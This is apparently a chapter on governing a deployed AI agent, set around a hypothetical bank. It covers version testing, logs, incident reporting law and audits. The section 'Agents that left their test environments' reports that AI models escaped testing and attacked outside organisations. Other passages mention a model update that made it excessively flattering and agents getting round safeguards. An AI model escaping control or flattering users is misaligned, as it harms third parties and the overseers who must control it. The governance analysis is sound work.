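Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before placing it on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

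This resembles the FDA's arrangement, except that for credit scoring the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the list of planned changes. A deployer can also become a provider by making a substantial modification. If the bank buys a credit-scoring system and retrains it on its own customers' data, the bank may take on all the provider's duties.

The definition does not specify how much change is enough to affect compliance. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same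 system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

The paper proposes that a system remains the same over time if three things don't change: its function, the commitments that define working properly (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets those commitments overall. By this test, the triage system has probably become a new one, because the fairness constraints and new explanations changed its commitments. The provider could have avoided this by specifying the changes in advance.

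The test is useful because it covers more than accuracy, but the third condition needs a tolerance. Without one, the refund agent would become a new system if its measured error rate moved from 2% to 2.1%. The paper allows a tolerance to be built into the formula that combines the commitments into a single score, so any argument over how much change is too much would be about that formula.

The triage provider has also licensed the system to twelve institutions, and if each adjusts its copy, evidence from one hospital may not apply to the others. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* argues that the Act has no auditable criterion of its own for deciding when two copies count as the same system.

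### Banks that use vendors' models

The US model risk guidance, SR 26-2, has a short section on vendors' products. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology, but applies the same principles to these products as to the bank's own models. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, validating it, and checking that it remains accurate and fit for purpose while in use. A bank that customises the model should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

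The section contains nothing on how a bank should learn that a vendor has changed a model. Monitoring may not reveal the change in time. If a vendor updates a credit model every six months and defaults take at least a year to appear, the vendor will have replaced each version before the bank can judge it. The guidance does not cover the refund agent's model, because that model is generative.

### Testing and releasing a new version

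A deployer can handle most updates with a routine that software engineers have long used. The deployer keeps the system on a fixed version, reruns a standing set of tests on the new version, gives it a small share of the work, compares the two versions, and goes back to the old one if the new one is worse.

The bank keeps the model version fixed by requesting a specific dated model from the laboratory, rather than a name that always points to the newest one. It stores the model's version number with the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and settings as one numbered release, so that staff can tell which model and setup produced a given refund.

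The same version of a model can still behave differently if the laboratory changes the software around it. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described infrastructure faults that had degraded some of its models' answers for weeks. In the worst hour, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. The bank could therefore send the agent the same 200 questions every night and investigate if the number of wrong answers jumps.

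The standing test set might contain 2,000 past refund requests with answers that staff have agreed on, including every kind of request the agent has previously got wrong. The new version handles them with a refund tool that makes no payments. Because answers can vary from run to run, the bank should run each case several times. It also has to replace old cases when the refund policy changes, or the new version will be marked wrong for following the current policy.

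If the new version passes, the bank gives it a random 5% of conversations and its own daily refund cap of €2,500. The bank issues about 1,000 refunds a day, so the new version would issue about 50 of them. The bank could decide in advance to withdraw it if more than five of its first 100 refunds are wrongful. Under that rule, a version with the old 2% error rate would have less than a 2% chance of being withdrawn, and one with a 10% error rate would have about a 94% chance.

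Such a trial finds large failures but not small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the bank would need about 3,800 graded refunds from each version. At 50 a day, that takes 76 days. Increasing the new version's share to 20% after a quiet first week would shorten the remaining wait to about 17 days, but would expose more customers to any fault.

Comparing versions of a model on a bank of tests reveals only the changes that those tests measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

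Returning to an earlier release is easy only if that release still works. The bank has to restore the model, instructions and tool descriptions together, and should rehearse doing so, since Knight Capital's losses grew when its staff removed the wrong code. The bank cannot restore a model that the laboratory has retired, and restoring an earlier release does not recover refunds already paid. The FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria or a plan for returning to a previous version, but does not specify what the criteria should be.

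Many organisations lack the tools for this routine. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger et al., 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with companies and public agencies, many of them Swedish. It recommends setting thresholds before each stage of a release and treating them as provisional until the system is in real use. Automatic releases with full traceability and built-in comparison of versions appear only at the fourth of five levels on the maturity scale it adopts from Microsoft.

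### A better average and a worse group

Suppose the laboratory offers a new model, and the bank runs it and the current model on its 2,000 test cases. Staff count both wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals as errors. The cases match the bank's customers, 5% of whom write in Polish.

| Test cases | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 in other languages | 76 (4.0%) | 48 (2.5%) |
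| 100 in Polish | 4 (4.0%) | 12 (12.0%) |
| **All 2,000** | **80 (4.0%)** | **60 (3.0%)** |

The new version makes a quarter fewer errors overall, but its error rate for Polish customers has tripled. A bank that looked only at the bottom row would miss that increase and release the new version.

With only 100 Polish cases, the bank should check whether this is due to chance. Suppose the new version got ten cases wrong that the old one got right, and two right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if the bank checks only one group. If it checks twenty, it should expect roughly one such result by chance, so it is worth grading another 400 Polish cases before deciding.

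If the larger sample confirms the problem, the bank does not have to choose one version for everyone. It can send Polish conversations to the old version and all others to the new one. At 1,000 refund decisions a day, the expected errors would be:

| Customers | Old version for all | New version for all | Old version for Polish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages (950 decisions) | 38 | 24 | 24 |
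| Polish (50 decisions) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Errors a day** | **40** | **30** | **26** |

Splitting the cases between the old and new versions produces the fewest errors, but the bank has to monitor both, and the split can last only until the laboratory retires the old one. In the meantime, the bank can try to fix the new version with clearer instructions in Polish, then rerun all 2,000 cases to check whether the fix has made results worse on other cases.

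The bank should decide before testing which groups to check and how large a decline it will accept, because a bad result is tempting to excuse once the average looks good. The FDA asks device makers similar questions about high-risk patient groups, and about how they will ensure that a gain on one measure does not cause an unacceptable loss on another.

### How much notice, and what to retest

Few documents specify how early a vendor should warn its customers about a new model. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them and keep it up to date, but it sets no notice period. The FDA has only asked for ideas on this. Some laboratories make their own promises. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

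Deployers get similarly little help in deciding what to retest. Repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful, and people would soon start to skip tests. The bank could match the tests to the change:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New fee schedule | Questions about fees, and refunds of the fees that changed |
| New instructions | The whole standing test set, by customer group |
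| New tool | Permissions, harmful combinations with other tools, and the agent's risk tier |
| New model | All of the above, planted attacks, the stop procedure, and the error rates of the automated grader and the monitor |

The last entry is easy to overlook. A new model may write down less of its reasoning or make mistakes that are new to the grader. The agent could then look better after an update only because the bank's checks miss more of its errors.

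Until a standard exists, the bank has to settle these matters in its contract. It could ask the laboratory to keep each dated version available for a fixed period, to run the old and new versions side by side, and to announce changes to filters and other surrounding software. The notice period has to be at least as long as the bank's testing. The bank might need one week to run the standing test set, two weeks to correct the instructions, one week with the new model handling 5% of conversations, and about two and a half weeks with it handling 20%. That would take about 45 of the 60 days' notice, provided the replacement model is available on the day the notice arrives.

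## Keeping logs and reporting incidents

The bank can use a numbered release to check how it set up the refund agent on a given day, but not what the agent did. Suppose a customer complains that the agent refunded a €40 charge in March and refused to refund an identical one in April. The bank changed the model in between, so running her messages through today's version won't explain either decision. Staff need a *log*, a time-stamped record of what the agent received, did and produced.

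### What a log has to contain

With a good log, someone who was not there can work out what the agent did, what information it had and why the surrounding software allowed it. For the March refund, the log might contain the following:

| Item | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Request at 14:03:07, payment released at 15:03:07 | In what order did things happen? |
| Identifiers | Conversation 88213, refund 5507, copy 14 of the agent | Which records belong together? |
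| Version | Release 31, including the dated model and its settings | Which model and setup produced this? |
| Instructions | The full text for release 31 | What had the bank told the agent to do? |
| Inputs | The customer's messages, the account records and the policy text | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool calls | A lookup of charges, a refund request for €40, the tool's replies | What did it try to do, and did it work? |
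| Checks and approvals | Under €50, daily total under the cap, no approval needed | Why did the software allow it? |
| Outputs | The message to the customer and the payment | What was the effect? |

It is easy to record an agent's inputs in too little detail. If the log says only "read the fee schedule" and the schedule has since changed, nobody can tell whether the agent saw a fee of €5 or €7. The bank has to keep the text the agent read, or a reference to a stored version that nobody can overwrite.

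The log should also include rejected requests. If an agent asks for 300 refunds above €50 in one evening, it does no damage because the tool rejects them all, but somebody should find out why it made the requests. For approvals, the bank should record who approved the action, what was on their screen and how long they took. If the laboratory supplies the model's written reasoning, it is worth keeping, though it may leave out what led to the decision.

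Replaying a conversation cannot replace a log, because a generative model can answer the same input differently each time. The bank could run the April conversation 100 times on the old release and find that the model refuses the refund 12 times. That would help find the cause, but it would not establish what happened on the day.

Long tasks produce much larger logs. The agent for disputed card charges takes about 40 steps, and at each step the software sends the model the whole history so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, storing the full history at every step takes 1.64 million tokens per dispute, while storing only the additions takes 80,000. The shorter log is enough if it also records when the software cut or summarised the history. Otherwise, an investigator might assume that a merchant's email was still in the model's input when the software had removed it ten steps earlier.

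The bank must also be able to show that nobody has edited the log. A common technique uses a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if the text does. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters one entry has to recompute the hashes in all later entries to hide the change. If the bank deposits the latest hash with an outside party every night, even recomputing them will not hide it.

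### How long the EU AI Act requires organisations to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The provider has to work out which fields serve these purposes. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the result.

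Article 19 requires providers to keep whichever of these logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires. These duties start in December 2027 for the bank's credit-scoring model and do not cover the refund agent.

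The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a credit model, because defaults appear much later. If a lender deleted its logs after six months, then by the time a borrower defaulted it would have no record of the information the model had about that borrower. The lender would do better to base the retention period on how late a complaint or a bad outcome can arrive.

### Draft standards for logs and incident records

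The main technical standard will be ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft that describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. An information model is a shared description of events and their fields. With one, software could join the bank's records to a vendor's without someone first working out what each column means.

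An international standard has no legal effect under the Act by itself. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps its clauses to the Act. Once the Commission accepts that mapping, providers that follow the European standard get the presumption of conformity. In June, the international text had reached its final draft, while the European one had only gone out to national members for comment.

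A European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is also in preparation. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the duties start for credit scoring. Providers can reasonably begin with the final draft and adjust the details later, since texts at that stage seldom change much.

Standard formats for incident reports are further off. ISO lists ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data elements for reporting AI incidents, as a registered project, and a working group has prepared a draft.

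### Privacy and records held by several companies

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a refund is also a large store of personal data, because customers mention divorces and illnesses when they explain why they want their money back. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), which discusses a report published in January by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists data minimisation among the existing duties that apply to agents. Data minimisation means holding only the personal data needed for a given purpose, which is hard to judge for logs because investigators seldom know in advance which data they will need.

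The bank can reduce the conflict by treating parts of the log differently. For instance, it could keep full conversations for a year and then only the structured fields, with a code in place of the customer's name. Staff who grade refunds would see a copy without account numbers, and the system would record everyone who opened the full version. If an incident requires the bank to suspend deletion, it should do so only for the affected records.

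Deletion also conflicts with the chain of hashes, because removing an entry looks the same as tampering. One way around this is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

Even a perfect log at the bank is only part of the record. The laboratory knows which filters it applied and whether its servers had a fault that afternoon. The email provider knows when a message was sent, and the payment processor knows when the money was transferred. Articles 19 and 26 require each company to keep the records it controls, but neither article makes anyone responsible for putting them together.

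To join the records, the bank needs synchronized clocks and an identifier that stays with the request through every system. If the laboratory's clock runs three seconds ahead, a refund can appear to have been issued before the model requested it. Vendors also delete their records on their own schedules. If the laboratory keeps requests for 30 days and a complaint arrives on day 45, the bank will have no laboratory record to compare with its own. The contract should therefore let the bank require the vendor to stop deleting records and provide copies.

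### From detection to correction

Suppose the dispute agent attaches a customer's bank statement to an email and sends it to the wrong merchant. *Detection* comes a day later and from outside the bank, when the merchant writes at 9:20 on Tuesday to ask why it received the statement.

*Containment* comes next. At 9:35 a supervisor revokes the agent's permission to send email, so it can't send any more statements. The agent's other work can continue, because staff have no reason yet to suspect a problem with that work.

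The bank then *preserves the evidence*. It suspends deletion of the relevant logs, saves the running release with its instructions and contact list, and asks the laboratory and the email provider to hold their records. It has to do this before anyone repairs the agent, because an engineer who rewrites the instructions at 9:40 may fix the fault but make it impossible to explain. Until the provider of a high-risk system has informed the authorities, Article 73 of the AI Act forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the Digital Omnibus amendments, published in the amended text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces parts of the Act, may also order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents.

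*Classification* means working out how bad the incident is and which rules apply. Staff search the log for every attachment the agent sent in the past month and find 1,200. Seven went to a merchant with a name similar to the right one's, all after an update to the contact list. Without a searchable log, the bank would know of only one misdirected statement and could not rule out hundreds. The seven errors are a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but not a serious incident under the AI Act, because the agent is not a high-risk system.

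Under the GDPR, the bank must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the 72 hours start with the merchant's email, the deadline is 9:20 on Friday. The bank can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. It must also tell the seven customers if the risk to them is high.

Financial firms have shorter deadlines for more disruptive failures. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a firm must send a first notice of a major IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks must inform their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted their operations. Seven misdirected statements would probably trigger neither duty, but a refund agent that paid everyone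 until the bank had to close its chat might trigger both.

For *correction*, the bank asks the merchants to delete the statements. It also removes the cause by having ordinary software take the merchant's address from the dispute record, so that the model no longer chooses it. The bank adds the seven cases to its standing test set, restores the email permission and reads a larger sample of messages for a month.

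### Four sets of reporting duties

The main AI-specific reporting rules cover high-risk systems or the most advanced models, and they differ in nearly every detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose models, which SB 53 defines by the amount of computation used in training.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
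|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or in some cases the AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies formally since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest |
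| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that signed it and whose models pose systemic risk, to the AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | The legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside tests built to provoke this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
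| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of the four would require the bank to report anything about its refund agent. Under the AI Act, deployers have reporting duties only for high-risk systems. Article 26 requires them to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities. A delay can leave the provider short of time, because under Article 73 the provider's 15 days to report can run from the moment the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a bank discussed a discriminatory credit score internally for a week before telling its vendor, the vendor would lose nearly half of that time.

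The duty to report depends on what counts as a serious incident. The European Commission began consulting on draft guidance on 26 September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Commission says the draft clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the new rules relate to other legal duties. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

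The Act limits double reporting for banks. According to A&O Shearman, firms that already report IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act need to report an AI incident separately only if it involves fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan approvals. Under the Omnibus, providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model generally report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority, but systems provided by regulated financial institutions can fall outside this arrangement.

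Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets the deadlines in days. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the code. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers less reason to hold one up past the deadline.

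The triggers leave out most near misses. If an agent tries to delete a hospital's records and a permission check stops it, usually none of these rules require a report, although other hospitals using the same agent would want to know. California's clause on deception comes closest to covering near misses, since it requires no injury. Requiring a report of every near miss would overwhelm the authorities, because software so often blocks agents' requests. A narrower duty to report only attempts that were stopped by the last safeguard would be more useful.

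### How often incidents show evidence of these duties

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) compares real AI failures with the legal duties that are supposed to catch them. It covers 480 of the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. These are the incidents from 2020 to 2026 that remained after the study excluded deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with governing deployed systems.

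They then used software to look for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR. For Article 72, on post-market monitoring, the software checked how the incident came to light and whether the reports contained words related to monitoring. For Article 73, it combined a marker of severity with evidence of formal reporting. For each provision that applied, it classed the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

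| Duty | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Serious incident report (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which it would apply |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Present in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system (NIST) | Present in 57.5% |
| GDPR duties overall | Applied to 219 incidents; evidence insufficient in 92.2% of them |

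In these percentages, "non-compliant" means that public reports contain no sign of the measure, which is not a legal finding. Companies send Article 73 reports to an authority, so journalists may never hear of them. Most of these companies also could not have broken the AI Act's monitoring and reporting duties, which did not formally apply until August 2026. The study is better read as a test of whether outsiders can see any sign of these practices when a system fails.

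Organisations withdrew or suspended the system in more than half of the cases, but usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Only 24 of the 480 incidents came to light through an organisation's own monitoring, and the rest through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits.

Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to a comparison between those two groups. Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. They present this as a reason to invest in monitoring first, but warn that 24 cases is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that the software used the method of detection as evidence of monitoring, so an incident found by a company's own monitoring was likely to count as compliant by definition. The seventeenfold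 difference is therefore weak evidence of what monitoring achieves.

The study found evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, in only 0.4% of incidents. This figure also deserves caution, because these assessments are mostly internal documents that public reports would rarely mention. The study's list of coded provisions omits the GDPR article that requires the assessments, so it is also unclear how the software looked for them.

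Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database is biased, because incidents that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom become public. The true share of incidents detected internally is therefore probably well above 5%. Still, a bank should plan for the possibility that a merchant or a reporter may notice a failure first, and give such people a contact address that staff check.

### Agents that left their test environments

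The most prominent incidents of 2026 began inside AI laboratories. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

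Both companies published accounts of what had happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

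On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. If proceedings open in December, they will begin about five months after OpenAI's disclosure.

Mandatory reports might have given the authorities a fuller account sooner, but the existing rules probably did not require any. The published accounts describe hacked organisations and mention no deaths or injuries, so the incidents probably fall outside California's definition. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit, if the law behind the code covers models being tested.

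### Whether the AI Act covers research testing

That proviso is now in dispute. Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers contest its reach.

The case against coverage is that both incidents happened during tests, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that gets out of a closed test by accident does not obviously fit that definition.

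People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. There is some support for this in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little left to cover. (A company could reply that it covers further work on a model already on the market.)

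The answer may therefore depend on whether each model was already on the market when it escaped. If it was, the Commission's position looks fairly strong. If the company had never released the model, the exclusion is a serious obstacle. That is odd from the hacked organisations' point of view, since they suffer the same damage either way. Unreleased models are often a laboratory's most capable and least tested.

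Data protection law gives regulators another route, because it has no general exemption for testing AI models. On 8 October the ICO said it had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). It also opened a call for evidence on agents and data protection, which closed on 20 November. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

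The same principle applies to deployers. Heaton notes that under UK law the business that uses an agent, rather than the company that built it, is mainly responsible for how the agent handles personal data. If one of the seven misdirected statements belonged to a customer in Britain, the bank could not defend itself by saying that the agent had picked the recipient.

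## Audits, certificates and outside assessors

The bank's own staff set the refund agent's limits, grade its refunds and write up its incidents. Customers, examiners and the board have only the staff's word that these controls work, unless someone who does not run the agent checks them. People use the word "audit" for very different checks of this kind. If a vendor says its product has passed an audit, the bank still needs to ask what the auditor examined and against what criteria.

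| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | Who does it | Criteria | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whether the bank's controls and procedures work | Bank employees outside the team that runs the system | The bank's policies and its regulators' guidance | The board, managers and bank examiners |
| Certification | How an organisation manages its AI systems | A certification company | A published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The public sees a certificate, but usually not the report |
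| Outcome audit | What a system's decisions do to people | An outside auditor | A measure that a law or contract specifies | Often the public, in summary |
| Assessment inside a developer | Models, training, monitoring and safety practices | Outside researchers with access to internal systems | The developer's safety claims, or questions the researchers choose | The public, after redactions |

### Internal audit

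Internal auditors work for the bank but usually report to the board's audit committee, so the managers they examine cannot easily silence them. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve says their role in model risk management is to judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies. They would generally not repeat the work of model developers and validators.

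For the credit-scoring model, the auditors would therefore check that the validators had the right data and enough expertise, and that somebody acted on the faults the validators found. They would not recalculate 10,000 default forecasts. They also need to read the validators' work, and not just confirm that the validators belong to a separate department, because SR 26-2 ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to organisational structure.

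The refund agent falls outside SR 26-2, but the OCC's framework for examiners includes internal audit as one source of evidence that an agent's controls still work. The auditors could test some of those controls completely. For example, a short database query would find any refund above €50 among the about 182,000 that the agent issues in six months.

Other controls take more thought to audit. Even at the agent's baseline error rate, the weekly sample should exceed its limit of eight wrongful refunds, which triggers extra grading, in about 11 of 26 weeks. If the file shows no such week in half a year, the chance of that happening by luck is about one in a million. Either the agent has become much more accurate or someone has been reclassifying wrongful refunds, and the auditors should find out which.

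The weakness of internal audit is that the bank writes most of the criteria. If its policy tolerated a 10% rate of wrongful refunds, the auditors could call that unwise but could not report a breach. Customers would not see the auditors' report either way.

### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI systems. The organisation has to assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, set objectives, decide what to measure, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it justifies this in a statement of applicability.

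A certification company normally reviews the documents first, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. For the refund agent, the certifier might ask who owns it, whether the bank has assessed its effect on customers, and whether staff did the weekly grading. It might also pick one week with too many wrongful refunds and ask to see how the bank found and removed the cause.

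A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the certifiers. The general rules for companies that certify management systems already prohibit them from consulting on a system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know about AI and how the certifier works out the time an audit needs. Without such rules, a certifier could send someone who knows only factory quality control and finish the audit in a day.

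Neither standard sets a maximum acceptable error rate. One bank could aim for at most 2% wrongful refunds and another for at most 12%, and both could earn the certificate by measuring the rate, reporting it and correcting deviations from their own target. The certifier samples records to check whether this process works, but does not judge whether individual refunds were correct. An organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a vendor's certificate may not cover the product the bank is buying.

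Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier had assessed how the company manages AI and had given no opinion on what a later model would do in a test environment, so the certificate is compatible with one of the company's models escaping from a test, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

A certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a certified vendor should be able to produce a monitoring plan and a record of past corrections within days. A vendor that cannot has probably let its management system lapse. The buyer should also ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. The certificate does not give a provider the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act that it can get by following EN 18286.

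### New York City's audits of hiring tools

An outcome audit examines the decisions a system produces. The best-known legal requirement for one is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool* to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

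Suppose the bank buys software that reads CVs and decides who gets an interview at its New York branch. The auditor works out a *selection rate* for each group, which is the share of its candidates whom the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

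US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the bank could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination case.

The ratio is attractive mainly because it is easy to compute, but it can mislead. If the tool selected 10 of 50 women and 15 of 50 men, the ratio would also be 0.67, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the tool treated both groups equally. When most candidates pass, the ratio can be close to 1 even if rejection rates differ widely. A tool that passes 88% of women and 98% of men has a ratio of 0.90, yet it rejects women at six times the rate of men. A tool that picked candidates at random would also have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample, though it would be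 useless for hiring.

The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same product, which can hide a problem at one of them. Say the bank's tool selected 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, while at other employers it selected 3,000 of 10,000 in each group. The pooled rates are 29.1% and 30%, which gives a ratio of 0.97. The bank could publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.67.

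Compliance appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the required notices from 13. Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because outsiders cannot tell which employers use a tool the law covers. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters rely on the output less than this, and publish nothing.

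Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and also traced the problems to the law's unclear definitions of the tools and of an independent auditor, which left auditors, vendors and employers to decide among themselves what the terms meant.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. That count may be a poor guide to how many problems there were, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

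A candidate rarely knows that software rejected her, so an agency that waits for complaints will receive few. Audits under Local Law 144 have a precise criterion and a published result, which most other AI audits lack. But nobody can establish which employers have to comply, and a more sophisticated fairness measure would not solve that problem.

### Examining process and outcomes together

A certifier examines only the process, while an auditor under Local Law 144 examines only the outcomes. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), a team mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, have built a prototype that covers both. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they call their approach *assurance*, a term borrowed from accounting. They define an audit as mostly looking at outcomes after launch to determine what is wrong. Assurance also covers how people built and run the system, can happen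 at any stage, and aims to improve the system.

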